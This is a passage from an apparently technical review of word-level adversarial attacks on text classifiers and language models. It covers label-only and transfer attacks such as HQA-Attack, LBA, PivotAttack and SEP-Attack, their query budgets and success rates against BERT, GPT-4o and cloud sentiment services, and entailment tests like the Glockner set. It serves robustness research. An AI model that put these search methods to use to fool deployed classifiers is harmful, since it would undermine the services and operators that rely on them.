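GAversary lowered accuracy the most in all four cases, but unlike BAE, it sets no limits on part of speech or similarity, so the results don't show that the genetic search was responsible. Some of its swaps also change facts. In a news item about space tourism, it changed "Congress" to "Senate", and elsewhere it replaced Melbourne with other Australian cities. It sometimes changed "the" to "per", although the paper states that it never selects stop words.

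The paper also gives inconsistent population sizes, 60 in one place and 20 in another. Even 20 individuals with five mutations each would require 100 mutations before the first round of selection, and each mutation has to query the model about its candidates. An average of 92 queries is possible only if the attack often stops early or reuses stored scores.

Attacks that made more queries did not always take longer. On part of the MR test set, GAversary took 66 seconds to attack the CNN, while BAE took 666, probably because BAE has to run BERT to generate its candidates. The two attacks took about the same time when the target was BERT.

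Older search methods are a harder comparison for GAversary than BAE and A2T. GAversary's results on MR correspond to a 77% success rate against BERT. When Berger and colleagues removed the constraints, a search that ranks words by blanking them out succeeded on 99.6% of MR reviews against a BERT model from the same toolkit. That search used 154 queries and changed 16.6% of the words, while GAversary used 133 queries and changed 20.7%.

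## Attacks without scores or gradients, and tests on large language models

Greedy and population searches need to know how far each swap lowers the correct label's probability. *TextDecepter* (2020) points out that a service can easily hide these probabilities, which makes it hard to tell which words matter. An attacker who sees only labels can either search with the labels alone or build the altered texts using other models and hope the texts also fool the victim model.

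In the toy case, a label-only search that starts from the original text gets no useful feedback until it happens to try "picture" and "fine" together.

### Working backwards from a text that already fools the model

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, avoided this problem by starting at the other end. Their attack first changes many words at random until the label flips, then makes the text as similar to the original as it can. Score-based attacks lower a probability while limiting the damage to the text. The label-only version turns this around:

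> The attacker maximises the similarity between x and x′, subject to the victim's label for x′ being wrong.

A sentence encoder on the attacker's own computer measures the similarity, so only the check of the label costs a query.

In the toy case, making all three swaps gives "a quaint picture with fine acting", which the classifier labels "negative". The attacker then tries restoring each original word. Restoring "film" or "great" makes the label correct again, but restoring "charming" leaves it wrong. The result is PF, the solution that greedy search missed, and neither of its two changes can be undone without correcting the label. This takes at most six queries. The method can also stop at a text that has more changes than the best solution, because no single word in it can be restored.

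The full attack has three stages:

1. It replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label flips or 30% of the words have changed. The synonyms are up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech.
2. It tests which original words it can restore without correcting the label, then restores them in order of how much similarity each one gains. It stops when the next restoration would correct the label.
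3. It runs a genetic algorithm in which fitness is similarity to the original. A mutation restores a word if it can. Otherwise it tries every synonym and keeps the most similar text that the victim still misclassifies.

The table compares the results against BERT on 1,000 texts per dataset with the published results for TextFooler, which uses the model's output probabilities. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy under attack and the share of words changed.

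| Dataset | Accuracy before | TextFooler | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5; 16.7% | 7.4; 10.7% |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5; 22.0% | 5.8; 12.2% |
| Yelp | 96.5 | 6.6; 13.9% | 5.2; 6.4% |
| IMDB | 90.0 | 13.6; 6.1% | 1.1; 3.1% |
| SNLI | 89.1 | 4.0; 18.5% | 5.2; 16.7% |
| MNLI | 85.1 | 9.6; 15.4% | 5.2; 13.5% |

The label-only attack did better than TextFooler on five of the six datasets despite having less information, but the two attacks worked under different conditions. Unlike TextFooler, the label-only attack has no minimum similarity, and it keeps improving the text after the label has flipped. Maheshwary and colleagues report no query counts, but their settings allow 50 synonyms per word and up to 25 mutations per position, so a text with ten changed words could take 12,500 queries for the mutations alone.

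The later stages reduced the share of changed words proportionally more on IMDB's long texts than on SNLI's short ones. On IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words, restoring original words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.1%. Similarity to the original text, measured with an encoder, rose from 0.60 to 0.80 to 0.89. On SNLI, the share of changed words fell from 34.6% to 21.0% to 16.7%, but similarity reached only 0.45.

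Human evaluators gave 96% of the altered IMDB reviews and 92% of the altered SNLI pairs the same label as the originals. However, at least one of the published entailment examples is wrong. Its premise says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away. The original hypothesis was about reaching larger "ski resorts" in that time, and the attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts". BERT's answer changed from entailment to neutral, which is the right answer for the new pair.

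### HQA-Attack and a budget of 1,000 queries

Later attacks keep the random start and try to use fewer queries afterwards. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, treat the changes as movements of word vectors and estimate which direction to move them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *HQA-Attack* (2024) that these estimates are often inaccurate and waste queries.

HQA-Attack restores original words more carefully than the 2020 attack. After each restoration, it recalculates how much similarity the text would gain from restoring each remaining changed word, because the text is now different. If the starting text has n changed words, this stage takes between about n and n(n + 1)/2 queries, or about 20 to 210 queries for 20 changed words.

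The attack then looks for a better substitute for each word that it couldn't restore:

1. It tests five random synonyms on the victim and keeps the one that gives the most similar text while the label stays wrong.
2. It draws five synonyms of that word and measures how each would affect the similarity. This takes no queries.
3. It combines the results into a direction in the space of word vectors. It then chooses a synonym that lies in roughly that direction and keeps the label wrong.

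Let **v** be the vector of the word from step 1 and s the similarity of the text that contains it. Let **v**ⱼ and sⱼ be the same quantities for the j-th synonym drawn in step 2. The direction is:

> **u** = sum over j of αⱼ(**v**ⱼ − **v**), where αⱼ = (sⱼ − s) / (sum of |sₗ − s| over all the synonyms drawn)

Suppose there are only two synonyms, and one raises the similarity by 0.03 while the other lowers it by 0.01. Their weights are then 0.75 and −0.25, so the direction points towards the first word and away from the second.

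The table compares the attacks on BERT with a budget of 1,000 queries per text. Each cell gives the encoder similarity to the original and the share of words changed.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack | Genetic (2020) | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1.0% | 0.625; 14.5% | 0.673; 11.9% | 0.616; 14.6% | 0.742; 11.1% |
| AG News | 2.8% | 0.605; 17.8% | 0.632; 15.8% | 0.626; 16.1% | 0.738; 11.0% |
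| Yelp | 0.6% | 0.719; 10.4% | 0.738; 9.6% | 0.727; 9.9% | 0.819; 6.8% |
| IMDB | 0.1% | 0.832; 5.6% | 0.847; 5.2% | 0.840; 5.0% | 0.892; 3.6% |
| SNLI | 1.3% | 0.359; 18.5% | 0.387; 16.6% | 0.350; 19.9% | 0.542; 16.0% |

The four attacks share one accuracy figure per dataset because they use the same random start, which alone determines whether an attack succeeds. The near-perfect success rates therefore reflect how easily many random synonyms can flip the label. This agrees with the results of the unconstrained random search by Berger and colleagues.

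The careful restoration accounts for most of HQA-Attack's lead. When Liu and colleagues attacked a CNN with a version that restored words in the new way but then chose substitutes at random, the similarity on MR was 0.742, compared with 0.751 for the full attack and 0.686 for the best earlier attack. The simplified version also had higher similarity than the three earlier attacks on the other four classification datasets. Estimating a direction helped more on AG News, where it cut the share of changed words from 11.3% to 8.8%.

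Liu and colleagues also ran HQA-Attack on the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, with 100 MR reviews and at most 350 queries each. The altered reviews had an average similarity of 0.818 for Google and 0.834 for Alibaba, with 7.1% and 6.2% of the words changed.

### What happens with 50 to 100 queries

A budget of 1,000 queries is still large for one short review. *LBA* sets budgets as low as 50 and counts every query, including those used to create the random starting point.

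The attack samples texts much as MHA does, but it decides whether to accept a change before querying the victim. It proposes a new synonym for one of the words already changed in the starting text, then scores the new text on two factors. The first combines similarity, fluency and grammar, which the attacker can compute without the victim. The second estimates the position's importance from how often changes there have appeared in texts that fooled the victim. The attack queries the victim only about accepted proposals and uses each answer to update the importance estimates.

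The table shows attacks on BERT, and its last two columns give the share of words changed and the encoder similarity. The label-only attacks have the same success rate because they use the same initialization.

| Dataset and queries | TextFooler's success rate | Label-only success rate | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 25.2%; 0.761 | 14.0%; 0.848 |
| AG News, 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 33.7%; 0.718 | 14.3%; 0.850 |
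| Yelp, 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 23.7%; 0.794 | 8.2%; 0.926 |
| IMDB, 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 17.9%; 0.864 | 4.2%; 0.973 |

With a budget of 50 queries, TextFooler uses about 20 to rank the words in an average MR review, while random swaps can flip the label almost immediately. But random swaps produce much worse texts, and a small budget leaves few queries to improve them. LBA improves them faster than HQA-Attack, though its lead on short texts shrinks as the budget grows. With 150 queries on MR, both attacks had a similarity of about 0.874.

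People often chose the wrong label for texts that attacks had altered using few queries. Ten volunteers labelled MR reviews that each attack had altered using 100 queries. They chose the correct sentiment for 70.4% of LBA's reviews and for between 62.8% and 67.5% of the other attacks' reviews, including 65.2% of HQA-Attack's. In the HQA-Attack paper, ten volunteers labelled 87.4% of that attack's MR reviews correctly, but the attack had apparently used 1,000 queries. The reviews and volunteers differed between the two studies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many successes with few queries are not adversarial examples.

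Success rates fall sharply when an attack may change only a few words. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, ran eight label-only attacks with 100 queries and a cap on changed words. On MR, TextHoaxer succeeded against BERT on 37.0% of texts and LeapAttack on 37.6%, whereas both had succeeded on 93.6% in the LBA experiments with the same number of queries. The BERT models were not identical, but the cap more likely explains the difference. The successful attacks changed about 5% of the words, or roughly one word per review.

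PivotAttack starts from the original text instead of a heavily altered one. It looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that holds the label in place. To test a set S, the attack keeps its words, randomly masks some of the others, and asks the victim for a label. It repeats this and calculates:

> p(S) = share of the masked texts that keep the original label

A single label gives almost no information about a word's importance, so the attack keeps chosen words, masks others in many copies of the text, and uses the share of copies whose label is unchanged as a score. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not quite enough to preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" was. The attack then replaces the words in this pivot set with their neighbours in counter-fitted word embeddings.

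PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of MR reviews against BERT, compared with 41.3% for the best of the seven other attacks. The difference was smaller on SNLI, at 25.8% and 25.5%. The method for choosing which sets to test has a statistical guarantee, but the paper's settings make it almost meaningless. They ensure only a 15% chance that the chosen set's share is within 0.9 of the best possible share, and shares can't differ by more than 1. Choosing the pivot set at random lowered success against an LSTM only from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

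Different attacks also succeed on different texts. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) therefore run three label-only attacks in sequence under one query budget, starting each from the original text. They choose the sequence once, from the 210 possible orderings of three attacks out of a pool of seven, using a BERT model and 100 development texts from MR. They report that this fixed sequence beats the single attacks on other datasets and models.

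### Why some altered texts fool several models

Transfer attacks are plausible when the models learned from similar data. Kuleshov and colleagues attributed their attack's success to chance correlations, and two models trained on the same reviews, for example, will share some of them.

But examples made for a single model often transfer poorly. Maheshwary and colleagues tested other models on IMDB reviews they had altered to fool BERT. A CNN's accuracy fell from 89.2% on unaltered reviews to 85.0%, and an LSTM's fell from 89.8% to 86.9%. Reviews altered to fool the LSTM transferred somewhat better, lowering the CNN's accuracy to 73.6%. An attack that restores as many original words as possible leaves the text just on the wrong side of one model's boundary between labels, so a model with a slightly different boundary will often still classify it correctly.

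Transfer was much stronger on SNLI, where the pairs altered to fool BERT cut the accuracy of InferSent, an older entailment model, from 84.0% to 38.5%. The attack had also changed a larger share of the words on SNLI. Some of the apparent transfer may also come from invalid examples. If an alteration changes the correct answer, as with the skating resorts, every model that gives the new correct answer will be marked wrong.

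### SEP-Attack

An attacker can make transfer more likely by searching for texts that fool several surrogate models at once, because such texts depend less on the quirks of any one model. SEP-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on HQA-Attack, uses four surrogates. When the victim is BERT, for example, they are ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the margins by which the surrogates prefer the correct label y:

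> δ = sum over surrogates n of wₙ × [pₙ(y) − the highest probability that surrogate n gives to any other label]

Suppose there are two surrogates and two labels. The first surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, a margin of 0.60, and the second gives it 0.45, a margin of −0.10. With equal weights of 0.5, the weighted margin δ is 0.25. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.04, so the same text looks much closer to a successful attack. The attacker can't know which weights suit the victim, so SEP-Attack generates random weights and selects four sets that differ strongly.

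For each set of weights, the attack repeats the following steps ten times:

1. It deletes each word in turn to estimate its importance, and uses the estimates to set the order of replacement.
2. It replaces words with the synonyms that lower δ the most, until the text is at a distance of 0.20 from the original (presumably meaning that a fifth of the words have changed).
3. It restores the words that matter least until the distance is at most 0.15.

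Going past the limit and then back lets the attack drop words that turned out to matter little, which corrects some mistakes in the ranking. This produces up to 40 altered texts. SEP-Attack then replaces a few of the changed words in each text with close synonyms and checks whether the surrogates still misclassify the text. A text that still fools the surrogates after small changes should also fool another model. The attacker submits the ten best texts to the victim.

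The table gives success rates against BERT on 500 texts per dataset. "TextFooler on an ensemble" is an earlier transfer attack that runs TextFooler on surrogate models.

| Dataset | HQA-Attack, 100 queries | BBA, 100 queries | TextFooler on an ensemble, 10 queries | SEP-Attack, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 61.4% | 61.7% | 19.1% | 70.2% |
| AG News | 33.0% | 40.5% | 12.7% | 58.8% |
| Yelp | 34.4% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 93.0% |
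| IMDB | 27.8% | 45.4% | 37.4% | 99.1% |

On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack also succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud's sentiment service and 75.3% against Google Cloud's. HQA-Attack, with ten times as many queries, succeeded 55.4% of the time against Alibaba's and 37.1% against Google's.

The parts of the method meant to improve transfer contributed little. On AG News, random weights lowered the success rate against BERT from 58.8% to 57.3%, and skipping the final selection lowered it to 58.4%. The differences on Yelp are larger, but the 99.1% listed there for the full attack is probably a copying error, since it matches the main table's figure for IMDB. SEP-Attack's strength must come mostly from the search on the surrogates and its generous limit on changes. Liu and colleagues don't test a single surrogate under the same conditions, so the benefit of using four is unknown. The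 low query count leaves out the work on the surrogates, which the attacker has to train for the same task.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without being trained for the task. As *From Insight to Exploit* describes, the user supplies an instruction and the text, and a program converts the model's written answer into a label. A word-level attack on such a classifier changes only the text, not the instruction.

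A successful attack is harder to define when the model answers in writing. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) notes that a language model may answer with a label that isn't on the list. An attack that counts every answer except the correct one as a success will also count unlisted labels and refusals. Answers can also vary between runs on the same text. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for a decision model called Jev, uses a noise floor so that ordinary variation doesn't count as an effect of the attack.

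*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), usually called AdvGLUE, was an early benchmark for language models. It applied 14 attacks to tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes sentiment and entailment, and used crowd workers to check the altered texts. The language models of the time performed poorly on it. AdvGLUE is a fixed set, so it tests later models only on examples transferred from attacks on earlier ones. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model would resist an attack aimed directly at that model.

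### Examples transferred to language models

Liu and colleagues generated SEP-Attack's texts using small classifiers as surrogates, then submitted them to three language models. In the table, accuracy under attack is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AG News | 81.6% | 38.7% | 50% |
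| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yelp | 94.2% | 65.0% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | AG News | 75.0% | 41.6% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Yelp | 93.6% | 72.9% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | AG News | 82.4% | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yelp | 95.0% | 64.4% | 34% |

The attack fooled all three models less often than it fooled BERT, where it succeeded on 58.8% of AG News texts and 93.0% of Yelp reviews. The success rates on Yelp are still high for models the attacker had not used in the search. However, the main experiments include no human check. If the limit of 0.15 refers to the share of words, the attack could change about 23 words in an average Yelp review, enough to make the sentiment unclear to a person too.

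### Searches aimed directly at language models

*LBA* ran its search on three language models, with 50 queries per text on MR and 200 on Yelp. Each cell gives the approximate success rate and the share of words that LBA changed.

| Model | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 90%; 14.9% | 63%; 12.9% |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 97%; 11.4% | 75%; 9.8% |
| "GPT-4o" | 72%; 19.8% | 51%; 22.3% |

GPT-4o was the hardest to fool and required the most changes. The paper gives its version as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", which names a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model produced the answers. The main results omit the three models' clean accuracy, so they don't show how much the attack lowered accuracy.

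Another part of the study suggests that many of these successes are not valid. *LBA* used GPT-4o to judge whether texts that had fooled BERT still had their original sentiment. This also tests transfer, because the texts were built to fool a different model. The table compares GPT-4o's accuracy with that of the ten volunteers.

| Attack on BERT | MR, people | MR, GPT-4o | IMDB, people | IMDB, GPT-4o |
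|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic (2020) | 62.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 61.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 66.1% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 62.4% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 66.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on the original texts was 91.5% for MR and 93.3% for IMDB. Its accuracy fell by 25 to 31 percentage points on the altered MR reviews, but people did almost as badly. People saw somewhat different texts, which came from attacks with a larger query budget, but the similar results still suggest that most of GPT-4o's errors came from damage to the text. The direct search on GPT-4o changed even more words, so its 72% success rate on MR probably includes many reviews that people would also misjudge.

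Liang and colleagues ran their search against much smaller language models, with 100 queries and their stricter limit on changes. Each cell gives clean accuracy and PivotAttack's success rate. "Prompted" models received only an instruction, while the fine-tuned model was also trained on the task.

| Dataset | BERT | Gemma 3-1B, prompted | Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
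| Yelp | 96.5%; 9.7% | 81.7%; 39.8% | 89.0%; 16.1% | 98.3%; 3.9% |
| Amazon | 94.2%; 15.5% | 79.7%; 34.9% | 88.5%; 21.8% | 97.1%; 6.5% |
| MR | 85.0%; 47.5% | 71.5%; 62.2% | 79.7%; 44.1% | 97.0%; 32.1% |
| SST-2 | 98.6%; 30.6% | 61.0%; 54.6% | 85.3%; 52.6% | 95.8%; 29.6% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 79.1%; 39.7% | 19.6%; 88.7% | 23.7%; 93.5% | 64.0%; 46.2% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 more accurate and harder to fool on every dataset. The prompted models were often poor classifiers even before any attack, which makes the attacks' high success rates against them less meaningful. On Yahoo! Answers, which has ten labels, they classified fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses that almost any change to the text could overturn.

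### Newer models

The most recent evidence points to weaker effects on one system, Jev, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. *JevAdvBench* finds that classic edits such as synonym swaps "barely move" it. Jev makes decisions about described situations, so this result may not carry over to sentiment classification or entailment.

None of these studies reports a success rate against a frontier model released in 2026. Published figures cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (exact version uncertain), and open models with one to eight billion parameters. How often a word-level search would fool a current frontier model without also confusing human readers is unknown.

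## Attacks on entailment models

An entailment model classifies a pair of sentences, and the correct label depends on how the words in one relate to the words in the other. Replacing a word can therefore change the correct label even when the same replacement would make no difference in a film review. Most general attacks treat the pair like any other short text, changing a word or two and keeping the original label as the correct one.

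### One word in a pair

Attackers usually edit only the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "A couple drinking wine" and the hypothesis starts as an exact copy. The table shows how the correct label depends on the word that replaces "wine". The champagne example comes from Glockner and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| New word | Relation to "wine" | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| vino | Synonym | Entailment |
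| alcohol | Hypernym (a more general term) | Entailment |
| champagne | Hyponym (a more specific term) | Neutral |
| beer | Co-hyponym (another member of the same class) | Contradiction |

These rules have exceptions. Co-hyponyms don't always exclude each other, since a singer can also be a guitarist. Negation reverses the two middle rows: "Nobody is drinking wine" entails "Nobody is drinking champagne" but not "Nobody is drinking alcohol". An attack on an entailment model must therefore account for both the relation between the old word and the new one and the sentence around them. Word vectors and HowNet's sememes often fail to distinguish these relations.

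Hypotheses are also short, averaging eight or nine words in SNLI, so one swap changes more than a tenth of the sentence. Alzantot and colleagues capped changes at 25% of the words, which allows two swaps in a nine-word hypothesis. Under that cap, their simple baseline, which repeatedly mutates a single text, never succeeded.

When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler change words in random order, BERT's accuracy fell most on entailment. It dropped by 30 percentage points on SNLI, compared with 18 on the short film reviews of MR and 13 on AG News. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT is more fragile on entailment or more of the swaps changed the correct label.

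### How Glockner and colleagues built their test set

Glockner and colleagues changed the right answer on purpose. They wanted to know whether entailment models had learned simple facts about words, such as that a saxophone is not an electric guitar. They built their test pairs as follows:

1. They collected replacement words from websites for English learners and sorted them into topics such as colours, drinks and countries. They added antonyms from WordNet that had the same part of speech and similar GloVe vectors.
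2. They took premises from SNLI's training set that contained a word on these lists.
3. They copied each premise and replaced that word to create the hypothesis. Synonyms and hypernyms were meant to produce entailment, while antonyms and mutually exclusive co-hyponyms were meant to produce contradiction. Neutral pairs arose only as a by-product.
4. They discarded a hypothesis if the new word and its neighbour formed a bigram (a sequence of two words) that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. This removes sentences about "Michael Syria", which come from replacing "Jordan" in sentences about Michael Jordan.
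5. Three crowd workers checked each remaining pair.

Instead of choosing a label, the workers answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the sentences describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds new information, and whether the hypothesis is incorrect or ungrammatical. A single "yes" to the last question removed the pair. If the sentences described different events, the label was contradiction. If they described the same event, the label was neutral when the hypothesis added information and entailment when it did not. The majority decided the final label.

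This procedure left 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. Glockner and colleagues estimate that a person would label 94.1% of them correctly, compared with 87.7% for SNLI's test set, so the new pairs are easier for people.

The examples should have been easy for the models too. Every replacement word has a pretrained vector and appears in SNLI's training data, in anywhere from one example ("Portugal") to 248,051 ("man"). The premises also come from the training data, so unknown words or unfamiliar premises cannot explain a model's failures.

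### How the models of 2018 scored

Glockner and colleagues chose three models with different designs. Decomposable Attention matches each word of the premise with similar words in the hypothesis and compares them. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder turns each sentence into a separate vector and compares the vectors. ESIM reads both sentences with LSTMs and also matches words across them. KIM, which *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* introduced, extends ESIM by supplying the WordNet relation between each pair of matched words. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for models trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI (called MNLI in earlier sections).

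| Model | SNLI test set | New test set | New test set, with MultiNLI added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | not tested |

The three models without WordNet lost between 22 and 33 points, while KIM lost only 5. KIM had beaten ESIM by less than one point on SNLI's own test set, which therefore showed little of the difference between them. Nearly doubling the training data with MultiNLI helped but did not close the gap.

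Glockner and colleagues also tried a program that looks up the relation between the old word and the new one in WordNet and ignores the rest of the sentence. It scored 85.8%, better than all four neural models.

The scores are easy to misread because the set is so unbalanced. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than KIM or the WordNet program. Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set for training or as the main test of a model. A score on it is meaningful only if the model also does well on a balanced set such as SNLI's, as these models do.

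Accuracy by topic is more informative. The next table shows eight of the fourteen categories. All are mostly contradictions except the synonyms.

| Category | Example | ESIM | KIM | WordNet program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | red, blue | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 70.4% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Drinks | lemonade, beer | 63.7% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 35.9% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
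| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 25.4% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 21.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 99.7% | 92.1% | 70.5% |

ESIM's near-perfect score on synonyms probably doesn't reflect knowledge of word meanings. A model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share almost all their words would also get the synonyms right and the planets wrong. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (2017) reports that KIM beat ESIM in every category except synonyms. KIM's 5% on planets is odd, since WordNet has the relevant relations and the lookup program answered every planet pair correctly.

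Word vectors explain some of the errors. Like antonyms, mutually exclusive words such as "Mexico" and "Peru" tend to have similar vectors. Decomposable Attention, which doesn't adjust its vectors during training, correctly classified 46.2% of contradictions when the two words had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.6, but 20.2% when the similarity was above 0.9.

ESIM does adjust its vectors, so it can learn from training examples that two similar words exclude each other. Glockner and colleagues counted how many contradictions in the training data had the old word in the premise and the new word in the hypothesis:

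| Training contradictions with the word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM seems to have learned these facts one word pair at a time. Five to nine training examples of a pair were usually enough, but with none, it was wrong more often than right. The comparison isn't controlled, since common word pairs may also be easier for other reasons, but the size of the rise in accuracy supports Glockner and colleagues' conclusion that learning from labelled pairs is a very inefficient way to acquire simple word knowledge.

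### BERT and later models on the same pairs

BERT acquired much of this knowledge by learning to predict hidden words, before it saw any entailment pairs. *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Li and Sethy, 2019) reports that BERT, trained on SNLI alone, scored 91.1% on the Glockner set and 90.5% on the SNLI test set. A much smaller network of the same general type, trained from scratch, scored 82.2% on SNLI and 41.4% on the Glockner set. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 83.8% on the Glockner set, even though it nearly matched BERT on SNLI.

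BERT's total score is only a few points above the score for always answering "contradiction", but it found 91% of the contradictions and 96% of the entailments, so it could tell the two apart. It recognised only 11% of the neutral pairs, or about 5 of 47. It therefore mostly failed on pairs like wine and champagne, though 47 pairs are too few for firm conclusions.

Li and Sethy then gave BERT access to WordNet through its attention heads, the parts of the network that decide how much each word draws on every other word. They assigned one WordNet relation to each of five heads. For a premise word and a hypothesis word with vectors **w**₁ and **w**₂, head i computes:

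> score = (Lᵢ**w**₁) · (Rᵢ**w**₂) + b, if WordNet lists relation i between the two words
>
> score = (Lᵢ**w**₁) · (Rᵢ**w**₂), otherwise

Lᵢ and Rᵢ are learned matrices, and b is a fixed bonus. A softmax turns the scores into weights. With b = 10, the value in some of the experiments, the bonus multiplies a related word's weight relative to unrelated words by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the head puts almost all its weight on related words.

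BERT with WordNet reached 94.1% accuracy, matching estimated human accuracy. It now recognised 23% of the neutral pairs, or about 11 of 47. The gain came mostly from contradictions, which make up most of the set. The network must also learn what the relations imply. When Li and Sethy added WordNet to a smaller model only after training, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 51.0%. With WordNet during training as well, it reached 81.3%.

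BERT can do almost as well without WordNet or SNLI. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, trained models on MultiNLI. BERT-base scored 92.2% on the Glockner set and BERT-large scored 94.2%. MT-DNN, which trains BERT on nine additional language tasks, scored 92.9% and 94.8% at the same two sizes. Size and extra tasks made little difference, which suggests even the smaller networks had learned most of the word knowledge the set requires.

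The same models failed when the sentences shared their words but differed in structure. In one of Chien and Kalita's tests, the hypothesis is a run of consecutive words from the premise but does not follow from it. For example, "The ball by the bed rolled" does not entail "The bed rolled". Base BERT answered correctly on 9.5% of such pairs and large BERT on 31.4%. Both scored over 99% on the matching pairs where entailment was the right answer. BERT therefore still tended to answer "entailment" when words overlapped, a tendency that may explain ESIM's score on synonyms.

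None of these studies tests a large language model on the Glockner set. The nearest evidence comes from *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023), which used other simple inferences. People scored 97.55% on these, two versions of GPT-4 scored 84% and 100%, and no other model tested exceeded 53%. Some of the low scores may be due to the prompts, since changing the prompt raised LLaMA 2's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 39% to 61%, still far below that of a trained BERT. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023) found no good evidence that large language models beat smaller trained classifiers on entailment. Both assessments predate several generations of models, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

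### Two opposite failures

A model can fail by changing its answer when it shouldn't, or by keeping its answer when it should change it. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the terms "fickle" and "obstinate" for examples of the two failures. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and h(x) the answer a person would give. For an input x that the model classifies correctly and an altered version x′:

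> fickle: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although h(x′) = h(x)
>
> obstinate: f(x′) = f(x), although h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Synonym attacks search for examples whose predicted label changes when words are replaced with synonyms. In one example from Alzantot and colleagues, the premise describes a runner who "strives for the finish line", and the hypothesis is that a runner wants to head for it. The model predicted "entailment" with a probability of 86%. After the attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis, the model predicted "contradiction" with a probability of 43%, which was enough to make it the most probable of the three labels.

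The Glockner set mostly exposes models that keep the same answer when a word change alters the meaning. A premise entails an exact copy of itself. If "Mars" is changed to "Venus" in the copy, the right answer becomes "contradiction", and a model that still answers "entailment" has made this error. Only the synonym pairs, about a ninth of the set, mainly test for the opposite error, where a model changes its answer even though the meaning is the same.

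A model can do well on one kind of test and fail the other completely. A model that always answers "entailment" is immune to every synonym attack, because its answer never changes, but would score only 12% on the Glockner set. A model that answers "contradiction" at the slightest difference would do well on Glockner's contradictions, but any synonym would fool it.

The two kinds of test also choose examples differently. A score on Glockner's fixed pairs is an average over one set of changes, while a synonym attack keeps searching until a change works, so its score is closer to the worst case. Among BERT models trained on SNLI, the one attacked by TextFooler fell to 4.0% accuracy, while Li and Sethy's scored 91.1% on the Glockner set. Some of that gap is due to the search. An attacker who searched for the antonyms and co-hyponyms that BERT handles worst would presumably push its accuracy well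 below 91%.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* generates obstinate examples automatically by replacing one word with an antonym. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't always change the correct label. In a neutral pair, for example, an antonym may leave the relation just as uncertain. Glockner and colleagues avoided this problem by having people label every new pair.

### The general attacks on SNLI and MultiNLI

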